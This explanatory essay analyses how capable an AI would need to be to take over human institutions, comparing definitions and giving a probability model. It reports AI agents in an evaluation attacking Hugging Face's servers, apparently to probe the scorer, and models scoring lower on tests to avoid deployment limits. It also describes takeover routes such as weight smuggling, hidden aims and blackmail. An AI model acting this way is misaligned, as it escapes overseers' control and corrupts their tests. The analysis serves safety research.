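# The takeover capability level: how capable an AI must be to overpower human institutions

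## What an AI takeover is, and why its minimum capability matters

An AI takeover is an event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs that humans cannot take back. No such event has happened, and experts disagree about whether one could, partly because they disagree about how capable future systems will become. A chess program poses no threat to a government, however badly designed it is, but a system far better than every human at planning, persuasion, hacking and engineering might pose a great threat, if anyone can build one. Somewhere between the two there may be a takeover capability level, or takeover level, which is the lowest AI capability at which a takeover attempt has a specified chance of success against a given world.

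The definition refers to the world because an AI attempting a takeover would have to overcome human institutions. These include governments and their armed forces, courts, and companies, including those that build AI systems and own the computers they run on. The AI would also have to overcome these institutions' ability to coordinate. An AI that could outmanoeuvre any one ministry or firm might still lose to several that shared what they knew and acted together.

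### Takeovers, accidents, misuse and rogue incidents

Most research on the subject uses a wider term, "loss of control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, applies it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A takeover is narrower in two ways. First, the AI must overpower human institutions. A system running on rented servers that nobody can find is outside anyone's control, but governments and armies carry on as before. Second, regaining control must be impossible, not just extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme for responding to loss of control on that difference.

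A takeover need not kill anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a "permanent human disempowerment" in which people survive, and may even prosper, but humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. The philosopher Adam Bales, as summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), distinguishes three ways this could happen. AI systems might exercise power over humans directly (domination), weaken people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or come to play the main part in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement).

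Many AI failures fall far short of a takeover. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades failures by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The lowest grade, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm and are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, with human extinction as the example. The study excludes disempowerment without extinction, so its top grade covers only part of what a takeover could be.

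An incident from July 2026 belongs well below that top grade. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents (systems that act on their own through software tools) reached the internet and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents and moved to contain them. The case was alarming because the agents had acted together against a real company, but they did not gain lasting control of anything.

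The attack also doesn't look like a takeover attempt. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Joe Carlsmith counts an AI as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts the plan will help bring about a takeover. METR's investigators thought the attack served mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the severe harms that AI might cause according to who, if anyone, is the adversary. A mistake has no adversary. For instance, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, and causes a blackout. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who turns an AI system against critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI itself, which knowingly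 causes harm that its developer did not intend. The typical takeover scenario is a case of misalignment rather than a mistake or misuse, though the categories can mix. The paper's example is a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious human to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

If a general uses an obedient AI to seize a country, a human still holds the power, so the event is a coup rather than an AI takeover. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI systems follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a more obedient system is also more useful to a tyrant. Work that makes an AI takeover less likely may therefore do nothing to prevent human coups, or may make them easier.

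A harder case is what Bengio and colleagues call "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer supervise those decisions. As in a takeover, humans could end up unable to take control back. But this could happen without any AI system overpowering anyone, and fairly limited systems might be enough if people trusted them too much. A minimum capability for overpowering human institutions is therefore a poor guide to that danger, though it fits the "active" cases, in which AI systems work against human oversight.

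### Capability, propensity and misalignment

Whether an AI could take over is a separate question from whether it would try. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines the usual terms for these, capability and propensity. A model has the capability to do something if, barring unfavourable conditions, it would usually succeed when it tried. Its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model that knows how to instruct somebody to develop a bioweapon but refuses to do so has the capability without the propensity.

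The takeover level concerns capability alone. Engineers can rate how long a safe will resist particular tools without knowing whether anyone will try to break in. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) likewise set motive aside and asked whether AI systems could beat humanity "if (for whatever reason)" they were aimed at doing so.

Measuring a model's capability reveals little about how safely it will behave, and vice versa. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that offer models dangerous tools and record whether they use them under pressure, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour.

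Misalignment is a matter of propensity. Bengio and colleagues call an AI system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. They describe two ways in which this can happen:

- **Goal misspecification.** Developers give the system a goal that only approximates what they meant. In one experiment, human feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing people that it was right and no better at being right.
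- **Goal misgeneralisation.** The system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand for tendencies of this kind. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young attribute goals to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour. The argument about takeover does not require the AI to be conscious or malicious.

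Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but that people might also keep control of a misaligned one through sufficient safety measures. The takeover level is an attempt to quantify how capable a misaligned system could become before those measures failed, for the world as a whole.

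### The frontier and the offence-defence balance

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. If the frontier is below the takeover level, no existing AI can take over, whatever its goals, and the gap between the two is a safety margin. Developers raise the frontier by building more capable systems, and the takeover level rises or falls as the world becomes harder or easier to overpower.

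The offence-defence balance is how many resources, or how much capability, an attacker needs relative to a defender in order to win. In computer security, an intruder has the advantage of needing perhaps only one unrepaired flaw, while the defender must guard against all of them. But the defender owns the machines and can disconnect them or restore them from backups. New technology can shift the balance either way. Shah and colleagues, for example, propose using AI to patch flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. Where attacking is much easier than defending, a modestly capable AI could defeat a strong opponent, so the takeover level is low.

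Sienicki and Sienicki offer a simple way to write down a related contest. They let C_AI(t) stand for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI systems do. The gap between them is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

If AI capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the subtraction is only figurative for now. The trend in the gap also doesn't settle whether safeguards are adequate, because they may still have enough margin as it widens, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The formula covers only prevention, but a takeover has to defeat recovery as well. A society that failed to stop an attack but could rebuild and regain control afterwards would have suffered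 a catastrophe without a takeover.

### Why a minimum is worth asking about

Suppose a large bank runs its payments through an AI system whose goals conflict with those of its owners, and the system tries to gain power. Even below the takeover level, it could do a great deal of harm, such as diverting money, corrupting records and freezing payments for a week. Auditors would then notice, the regulator would step in, engineers would shut the system down and restore the accounts from backups, and the courts would spend years deciding who pays for the losses. People would lose money and might suffer other harm, but the institutions would survive and could learn from what happened.

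A system with the same goals but capability well above the takeover level would anticipate the audit. It would already have copies running where the engineers could not reach them, and the officials who might order a shutdown would depend on it or have received false information from it. The measures that worked in the first case would no longer be reliable, so whether a takeover happened would depend mostly on the AI's goals.

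The minimum capability level matters because it changes what a developer must show to argue that a system is safe. Below that level, the developer can argue that the system is unable to take over. Shah and colleagues describe this type of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, in connection with misuse. The developer tests for dangerous capabilities and shows that the system lacks them. This argument holds even if nobody knows what the system's goals are. Above the level, the developer can no longer make it and has to show something about the system's propensities instead.

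That is harder to do with present methods. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly measured capabilities and have lacked a comparable formal model of propensities, which the paper tries to provide. A system can also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise tests. This weakens capability tests too, since some models score lower when told that a high score would restrict their deployment. But the problem is worse for propensity tests, because a misaligned system with a reason to wait would also behave well.

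The takeover capability level is a less sharp threshold than the example suggests. It is defined by a stated chance of success, so a system just below it is only slightly less likely to succeed than one just above it. A weaker system may also do very great harm before anyone stops it.

### A short history of the idea

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener worried about machines escaping human control, but the modern discussion of what a machine would need to take over began with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagined an AI vastly more intelligent than any human, with "cognitive superpowers" that would let it hack software across the world, manipulate people and design weapons that could overpower human armies. He coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI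 systems with roughly human abilities could also defeat humanity if they became numerous and rich enough and worked together. He granted that people could try to switch off the servers, but thought a large population of AIs would probably find a way around that. If he is right, the minimum capability for a takeover is much lower than *Superintelligence* suggests.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a change in how researchers frame that risk. Early literature treated loss of control as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either crosses or does not, while later work treats it as a matter of degree. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary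 capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not an estimate of probability. The studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same results outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues also note that experts disagree on which capabilities an AI would need for loss of control, and how much of each.

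## How the takeover level has been defined

People who disagree about how much capability a takeover would need are sometimes thinking of different events. One person may be imagining an AI that all the world's armies together could not defeat, while another imagines one that would win because governments spent too long arguing about what to do. Researchers have proposed several terms for AI capable enough to take over, and this section compares five of them. Each describes a kind of AI system or a state of the world, so readers have to infer the minimum capability from the description.

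### Five definitions

The oldest of the five is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines in *Superintelligence* as "technological and other advantages" that give the power to dominate the world. Barrett and Baum (2016) quote this definition in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* and use the term in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an outcome back to the events that could combine to cause it. The outcome in their tree is a catastrophe in which an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, seizes control from humanity.

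For that to happen, the AI must gain a decisive strategic advantage and then act unsafely. It can gain the advantage only if an AI can improve itself that far, somebody builds the "seed" AI that starts the process, and attempts to contain it fail. Even then it might do no harm if its designers gave it safe goals, it developed safe goals by itself, or something deterred it. As Barrett and Baum use it, Bostrom's term therefore covers capability and position but, like the takeover level, leaves out propensity.

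Andrew Critch and David Krueger wanted a concept that did not depend on superintelligence. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that is "unstoppable" and at least as significant as everything humanity has done so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. "Unstoppable" means that no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every member agreed that they should. Changing the character of the transformation doesn't count as stopping it, so people might still have some influence over what a prepotent AI did to the world.

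They name three capabilities that might each make an AI prepotent:

- **Technological autonomy.** The AI outperforms the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals.
- **Replication speed.** The AI copies itself and uses up physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent host because it only has to get past the immune system.
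- **Social acumen.** The AI manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually.

On his website, Critch defines prepotent AI more loosely than *ARCHES* does, as AI that is globally transformative and "impossible or very difficult" to turn off through coordinated human effort. An AI could meet the *ARCHES* definition but not this one if it had already released an engineered plague that people could not stop, even though they could easily switch off the AI.

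Barten and Martin (2025) use the term "takeover-level AI" in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* for the systems that defenders would have to stop. They do not formally define it, but they describe two ways such an AI might take over. In the slower one, people build the AI into the economy and perhaps the armed forces while it conceals its aims and gathers resources until it can strike. In the faster one, which they call a "blitz", the AI attacks from inside the laboratory during or shortly after its development. It might be superhuman at hacking but only about as good as a human at long-term planning, and it would exploit weaknesses in existing infrastructure and weapon systems.

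Barten and Martin also want to use takeover-level AI for defence, provided that it reliably follows its owners' intentions. They suggest that such defensive systems might postpone or prevent a takeover. If so, an AI could be "takeover-level" and still have almost no chance of taking over, because equally capable AIs were defending against it. This makes the term ambiguous, since it then refers to a fixed grade of capability, while the capability an AI needs to take over depends on the defences it faces.

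Another definition comes from an online discussion among AI safety researchers about when an AI becomes "takeover-capable". An early version set the threshold at a 25% chance of taking over if nobody else had access to powerful AI. A critic objected that existing AI might already meet this definition, mainly because of the assumption that nobody else has powerful AI. A leading AI company that could count on never having a rival could take its time, build much stronger systems and perhaps dominate the world with them, even though its existing AI could not take over by itself.

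The revised version drops that assumption. An AI is takeover-capable once plausible interventions on known human-controlled institutions, within a few months, would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. An AI secretly running copies of itself on its developer's computers doesn't qualify if a government could defeat it by forcing the developer to improve its security. The critic then asked what intervention could stop a country such as China, which could build its own chip industry and put its data centres underground. The reply was that delaying a takeover counts as preventing it. The definition is meant to identify when even aggressive action by many parties might come too late, making a warning to the world much less useful. This definition is called the "intervention test" in the comparisons below.

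Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines a state of the world rather than a kind of AI. The world enters a "vulnerability-to-alignment condition" when AI systems are in a position to take over in a particular way and with a particular degree of ease. From then on, people's safety depends at least partly on the AI systems not choosing to try. Each type of takeover has its own condition, so a world might be vulnerable to many AI systems acting at once without being vulnerable to any one of them. An attempt can still fail after the world enters the condition, and Carlsmith lists making attempts fail as one way to avoid a takeover.

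### What the definitions fix and what they leave open

Any definition of this kind has to deal with the same six parameters, whether its author states them or not.

| | Decisive strategic advantage | Prepotent AI | Takeover-level AI | Intervention test | Vulnerability to alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | The AI with the advantage | Any collection of automated decision-makers, cooperating or not | A misaligned AI, or one whose owner wants it to take over | An AI alone, or humans using one | One AI or many, depending on the type of takeover |
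| **Against which world** | Whatever opposes the AI at the time (implied) | All humans alive at the time | Left open; defenders may have equally capable AI | Today's institutions, plus what they could change in a few months | The world as it is at the time |
| **With what access** | Part of the advantage | Whatever the AI has once deployed | A great deal in the slow scenario, little in the blitz | Whatever is left after the interventions | Whatever the AI systems have |
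| **Chance of success** | "Sufficient"; no figure | No figure; the wording implies near certainty | No figure | "Plausible"; 25% in the early version | No figure; varies with the ease of the takeover |
| **Over what period** | Left open | Left open | Left open | A few months for the response; open for the attempt | Left open |
| **Could humans stop it?** | Left open | No, even if they all agreed | Left open until the takeover, and then no | Not by plausible means | Perhaps, since attempts can fail |

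Definitions differ on whether to separate AI takeovers from coups by humans using AI. Under the intervention test, an AI qualifies if a group of humans could use it to seize control almost at once. This makes sense for deciding how heavily to guard a model against theft, because a stolen model used by a junta could be as disastrous as a misaligned one. But it puts coups and AI takeovers in the same category. Carlsmith separates them by outcome. He does not count an event as a full AI takeover if human members of the winning coalition keep a meaningful share of the power to steer the future and can still pursue their own values, though the event may be very bad for other reasons.

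Access causes more trouble, because most of the definitions combine it with capability. Bostrom's phrase "technological and other advantages" could include money, factories and official positions, so a mediocre AI that controlled half the world's industry might have the same advantage as a brilliant one that controlled nothing. Such a definition can help determine whether an AI could win, but not how capable it had to be, because nobody knows how much of the advantage came from its ability and how much from what people had already handed over. Prepotence has a similar problem. Critch and Krueger include AIs that become prepotent after deployment, so an AI could become prepotent without becoming any more capable, because people had connected it to more things.

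Definitions differ widely in the chance of success they require, and most don't give a number. "Sufficient" and "unstoppable" suggest that the AI would be almost certain to succeed. An AI with a 30% chance of takeover would have met the early version of the intervention test but fallen far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Researchers who agreed about everything such an AI could do could therefore still disagree about whether it had reached the dangerous level.

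The last row of the table obscures the most important disagreement. Critch and Krueger suppose that humans agree completely and then consider whether they could stop the AI. Researchers can try to answer that question from physics, engineering and military strength without predicting what parliaments will do. But the assumption makes the threshold very high, because in reality people may fail to stop an AI they could stop if they don't notice it, disagree about it, or are constrained by the law. Barten and Martin emphasize the legal obstacle. A defensive AI that follows its owners' intentions has to obey the law as they do, while an attacker can break into servers, spend stolen money and manipulate people into working for it. An AI police force would also have no grounds to act against an attacker that broke no laws.

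### Hard cases

**An AI that could destroy humanity but not rule or survive afterwards.** Suppose an AI could design and release a disease that killed everyone, but needed human engineers, power stations and spare parts to keep its servers running. It would stop working within weeks of the last human death. Critch and Krueger would count it as prepotent, because its effect on the world would be enormous and nobody could reverse it. They would also class it as misaligned prepotent AI, meaning that its deployment would make the world unsurvivable for humans. Neither category requires the AI itself to survive. The AI would not meet Bostrom's definition, because killing everyone isn't the same as dominating them.

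An AI that can destroy people can also threaten them, which makes the case less clear-cut. Barten and Martin imagine an AI that escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to fire it again unless people obey. An AI that needed human engineers to keep its servers running could try to rule through such threats. However, carrying out the final threat would also destroy the AI, so people might doubt that it would do so. The case tests the definitions only if the blackmail would fail, because otherwise the AI could rule.

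An AI might be able to win only because it already runs the armed forces. For example, a group of powerful states might give a fairly limited system command of their drones, missiles and communications. The system could then defeat everyone, though without that command it would be no more dangerous than an ordinary office program. Its position counts towards a decisive strategic advantage, and the case closely resembles Barten and Martin's slower scenario. The AI also meets Carlsmith's condition, because it is in a position to take over, whatever the reason.

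The intervention test is the exception. An army that still answers to humans is a human-controlled institution, and removing the AI from the chain of command is an intervention. The AI is not takeover-capable if officers could remove it within a few months without triggering a takeover attempt, but it is takeover-capable if the armed forces depend on it so completely that removal would take years. This result is useful because it directs attention to how quickly people could withdraw the AI's access, but it reveals little about the AI itself, whose abilities are the same in both situations.

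An AI could gain control slowly and lawfully. In one version of this case, the AI plans the whole thing. It earns money, wins contracts, gives ministers good advice and becomes indispensable, without committing a crime, until nobody can remove it. Most of the definitions cover this version because they set no time limit, and Critch and Krueger explicitly allow for nations ceding control gradually. The intervention test would cover it only near the end, when a few months of determined effort could no longer undo what had happened.

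In the other version, no AI plans to take control. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that ordinary, incremental improvements in AI could still leave humans without influence over their own societies. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and a company that depends on workers has to pay them. As AI takes over the work, these institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. Formal controls such as voting and consumer choice also weaken. The losses reinforce one another. For example, companies that earn most of their money from AI labour can spend it on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their economic position.

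People could see what was happening and still find it hard to stop, because a company or country that kept humans in their jobs might lose to competitors that replaced them. The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that people could never recover the influence they lost. Voters could still tax AI companies or reserve certain decisions for humans if they kept the legal right to do so. Whether they would act early enough depends on politics, and nobody has seen the process run to its end.

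Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotence includes gradual, unplanned disempowerment if it reaches a point where even a united humanity could not reverse it, because their "AI system" can be any collection of automated decision-makers, whether or not they cooperate. Carlsmith's scheme includes uncoordinated takeovers, but only if the AI systems involved are each seeking power. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, he also assumes that taking part in a takeover is a rational choice from the AI's point of view. His scheme would therefore not count it as a takeover if a million accounting and scheduling programs displaced human workers without seeking power.

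Humans might be able to stop an AI but fail to coordinate against it. Suppose that stopping it would require six countries to shut down their data centres in the same week. Each country could do this, and together they would certainly succeed. But each suspects that the others will keep their machines running and gain an advantage, so none acts and the AI wins. This AI is not prepotent, because humans could have stopped it if they had all acted together, but they lose control just as completely as if it were.

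Critch and Krueger do recognise a related failure, an "extinctive" AI, which is prepotent and leads humanity to extinction even though people could have prevented it at every point along the way. They note that this category may be very important but leave it aside. The intervention test handles failures of coordination better, because an intervention that no government would agree to is hardly plausible. Even so, people can disagree about what counts as plausible, since a treaty that looks impossible in ordinary times might be signed within a week of a serious attack.

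The results are as follows. The last row applies the working definition, whose terms follow the table.

| | Destroys but can't rule | Wins only through its military post | Slow and lawful, with a plan | Slow and lawful, without a plan | Stoppable but not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decisive strategic advantage** | No | Yes | Yes, once the advantage is complete | No; no single AI holds the advantage | Unclear |
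| **Prepotent AI** | Yes | Yes, if united humans could not stop it | Yes, once united humans could not reverse it | Yes, once united humans could not reverse it | No |
| **Takeover-level AI** | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Intervention test** | Unclear | Only if removing it would take too long | Only in the late stages | Unclear | Yes, if coordination is implausible |
| **Vulnerability to alignment** | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No; no AI is seeking power | Yes |
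| **Working definition** | No | Yes, with that access | Yes | No | Yes |

Many of the unclear entries result from the word "takeover", which the intervention test and Barten and Martin's term both use without specifying whether the AI has to end up in charge. Others result from not specifying whether the AI faces humans at their best or humans as they would actually behave.

### A working definition

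From here on, the takeover level means the lowest capability at which the best available attempt has at least probability *q* of lasting success, given the world's defences and the AI's access. In symbols, let P(c, A, D) be the chance that the best attempt succeeds when an AI with capability c and access A faces defences D. The takeover level is then

L(q, A, D) = the smallest c for which P(c, A, D) ≥ q.

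The "best available attempt" is the plan most likely to succeed among those the AI could think of and carry out. Carlsmith describes an AI weighing its chance of success against other things, such as how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way. An AI reluctant to kill might therefore choose a gentler plan instead, even if it is less likely to succeed. That reluctance is a propensity, so it does not affect the level. The chance of success is the actual probability, not the AI's own estimate, which may be badly wrong.

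"Lasting success" means an AI takeover as defined earlier. That definition excludes a coup whose human leaders keep the power and a case in which an AI destroys everyone and then shuts down.

The definition counts only the defences that people would actually use, including treaties that countries would sign but not those they merely could sign. This makes the level harder to estimate than a threshold based on what a united humanity could do, because it requires forecasting human behaviour as well as assessing technology. However, a threshold that assumed unity could class people as safe from an AI that would in fact defeat them. The definition also sets no time limit. An attempt could take an afternoon or thirty years, though a slower one is less likely to succeed because it gives people more chances to respond.

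Access means what the AI already has when the takeover attempt begins. If a general gives an AI the launch codes beforehand, they are part of its access, but if the AI gets them by deceiving the general, its success comes from its capability. The same AI can be above the takeover level for a system that commands the armed forces and below the level for a system with an office worker's permissions, so a claim about the takeover level is ambiguous unless it specifies the access.

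The definition still simplifies by treating capability as a single quantity, when an AI might be excellent at persuasion and poor at engineering, or the reverse. Critch and Krueger's three capabilities suggest several different minimums, since an AI that could take over by replicating quickly might have no social skills. Strictly, the takeover level is a boundary made up of many combinations of abilities, each just sufficient for takeover. Speaking of one level is still convenient when comparing systems whose abilities rise together.

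Whether an AI is takeover-capable depends on the probability *q*, so *q* has to be stated. Suppose the best attempts of three AI systems have a 2%, a 30% and a 95% chance of lasting success. All three are above the takeover level if *q* is 1%, the two strongest are above it if *q* is 25%, and only the strongest is above it if *q* is 90%. Raising *q* can never lower the level, because any AI with at least a 90% chance of success also has at least a 25% chance.

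The right value of *q* depends on the decision being made. A regulator deciding whether to allow a system's deployment might reject even a 1% chance of permanent human disempowerment. A researcher predicting when a takeover attempt would be more likely to succeed than fail needs a *q* of 50%. A *q* of zero would be useless for either purpose because every AI, including a chess program, would meet it. A *q* of 100% would also be useless, since no plan to overpower billions of people is certain to work.

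The figure also applies to one attempt by one AI or coalition. If a hundred independent attempts each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts would not be independent, because defenders would learn from the early failures and might shut down similar systems. But a society that set *q* at 25% and then allowed a hundred such attempts would run a far greater risk than people might assume from hearing that the AIs were below the takeover level.

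## Why the level depends on the world as well as the AI

The working definition makes the takeover level depend partly on the world's defences, so the same AI can be above the level in one world and below it in another. Some writers treat the danger as a fixed height instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, warns that people must get alignment right the first time they operate an AI at a "dangerous" level of intelligence. Joe Carlsmith quotes the warning in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, where he argues that the strength of the world matters too. The basic argument for including the world is short:

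1. A takeover is a contest between an AI and the human institutions it has to overpower.
2. The outcome of a contest depends on both sides.
3. So no capability is enough for a takeover in itself, only against a particular opponent.

The takeover capability level depends on the world much as the chess rating needed to win depends on the opponent. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 2,000 can expect to score about 76% against opponents rated 1,800 but about 24% against opponents rated 2,200.

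The first premise holds even if the AI meets no resistance. An AI that takes over before anyone notices has succeeded because the world was bad at detecting it, and better monitoring might have caught it in time. The second premise needs more care, because one side can be so strong that differences between its opponents don't affect the outcome, just as a chess grandmaster will beat even the best beginner.

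Yudkowsky thinks that an AI with "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and a reasonable channel to the outside world would easily gain overpowering capabilities that did not depend on human infrastructure. Carlsmith comments in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that much of this claim's plausibility comes from the words "sufficiently high". The claim could be true of some enormously capable AI without helping to identify the lowest capability that would be enough. Even if no defence could hold against an AI far beyond human ability, defences would still affect the takeover level. An AI at that level only just has the required chance of success, so slightly better defences would put it below the level.

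One of Yudkowsky's examples of dangerous AI is an AI smart enough to get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to mix the ingredients of a "nanosystem", a machine built at the molecular scale. Another is an AI that could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself. How smart an AI must be to do either depends on how secure the computers are and whether anybody checks what the hired person is mixing.

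### A superintelligence dropped from the sky

Carlsmith imagines a superintelligent AI dropping out of the sky into the present world. Such an AI might well have a decisive strategic advantage, though he isn't sure this would be true of the least capable system that still counted as superintelligent. But people would have to build any real system, and the world would have changed by the time they did. Carlsmith argues that they can try to shape those changes so that the AI doesn't have the advantage.

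A takeover plan that would work for an AI system in the present world might fail for the same system in a better defended one. At present, the system would find power companies running old software, governments that have never faced anything like it, and no other AI of similar ability. In the better defended world, slightly weaker AI systems would have spent years repairing software and watching networks for intruders, and many states and companies would have capable AI of their own. Carlsmith aims to keep the world "sufficiently empowered relative to any AI agent" that might try to take it over. He thinks this could be difficult if an AI gained power very quickly by copying or improving itself, or if it started far ahead of everyone else.

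The later world might also be easier to overpower, because armed forces may rely on automated weapons by then and companies may have stopped supervising their AI systems closely. An AI built by a company would also have access that one arriving from outside would lack, since it would start on the company's computers, among staff who are used to relying on it. A fair comparison of the two worlds therefore has to give the AI the same access in both.

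Developers might give up control deliberately. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists reasons they might release an AI, including competitive pressure, ethical conviction, confidence that it is safe, and desperation when they are close to death. He also describes an AI that officially only advises a company but controls it in practice, because its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

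Michael Nielsen (2025) has also called for more attention to the world's vulnerability, but for a different reason. In a talk on why experts disagree about existential risk, he argued that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, whether or not it escaped control. He thinks much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities without addressing the world's vulnerability to dangerous technologies. Stronger defences could help against both human misuse and AI takeover, and people could build them without knowing an AI's goals.

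### Absolute and relative readings

People can mean at least three things when they say an AI is capable enough to take over. On an absolute reading, any AI with a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a new pathogen, is takeover-capable wherever it is.

On an agent-relative reading, the level depends on how the AI compares with other agents, both human and artificial. An AI far more capable than any person might then pose little danger if a thousand equally capable systems opposed it, and the main worry is that capability will become concentrated. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay that compares futures containing one superintelligence with futures containing several, gives this reading some support. If there were several, humanity might survive as long as enough of them were aligned. Even if most were not, people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states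 do. The essay also warns that a world with several superintelligences would have its own risks.

The working definition uses a defence-relative reading, which compares the AI with everything that makes a takeover harder. Sotala gives the example of biological warfare, where the skill an AI needs to pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend against such attacks.

The three readings can give different results when circumstances change. If every AI in the world became twice as capable overnight, a takeover would be more feasible on the absolute reading. On the agent-relative reading, the AI systems would stand where they did relative to one another, but humans would have fallen further behind. On the defence-relative reading, the result would depend on whether the extra ability helped attackers or defenders more. If engineers instead disconnected every power station from the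 internet, an AI that planned to black out cities would find it harder. Only the defence-relative reading reflects this change, because no agent would have become more or less capable.

This reading still covers other agents, because AI systems working for humans are part of the world's defences. But it doesn't count every rival AI as a defender, because a rival with its own ambitions might fight the AI attempting a takeover or join in.

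Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that AI technology is not inherently offensive or defensive. The same pattern-recognition methods can help a defender spot an intruder or help the intruder avoid detection, so the effect depends on how people develop, deploy and control the technology. They assess its effects on society as a whole rather than on one adversary. They also distinguish a system's "raw capability potential", meaning what it can do before anyone adds safeguards, from who can use it and from the society around it. Capability can therefore be an absolute property of an AI, even though the takeover level also depends on the defenses of the society it faces.

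In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly improve safety but are not yet capable enough, "given our countermeasures", to disempower humanity. Better countermeasures would extend the sweet spot by raising the capability level needed for takeover, so people could get help from more capable systems that still could not take over.

### A model with several routes

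A simple model makes the dependence on the world precise. Let pᵢ be the chance that an AI succeeds by route i. This chance rises with the AI's capability, c, and with the advantage that its access gives it on that route, aᵢ. It falls as the defences on the route, dᵢ, get stronger. One curve with these properties is

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + aᵢ − dᵢ)/s)),

where s determines how gradually the chance changes. If capability and access together exactly match the defences, the AI has a 50% chance. With s set to 5, an AI that is 10 points ahead has a chance of about 88%, and one that is 10 points behind has a chance of about 12%. The smooth curve fits Carlsmith's remark that there may be no specific point at which an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, only a succession of systems that are each more likely to succeed.

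Each route has its own takeover level, Lᵢ, which is the lowest capability at which pᵢ reaches the required chance, *q*. An AI that can choose any one route will be takeover-capable as soon as a single route reaches *q*. The overall level is therefore the lowest of the route levels:

L = min(L₁, L₂, L₃, …).

The following example has three routes and a *q* of 50%. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these levels.

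| | Cyberattack | Political influence | Control of armed forces | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 60 | 70 | 90 | 60 |
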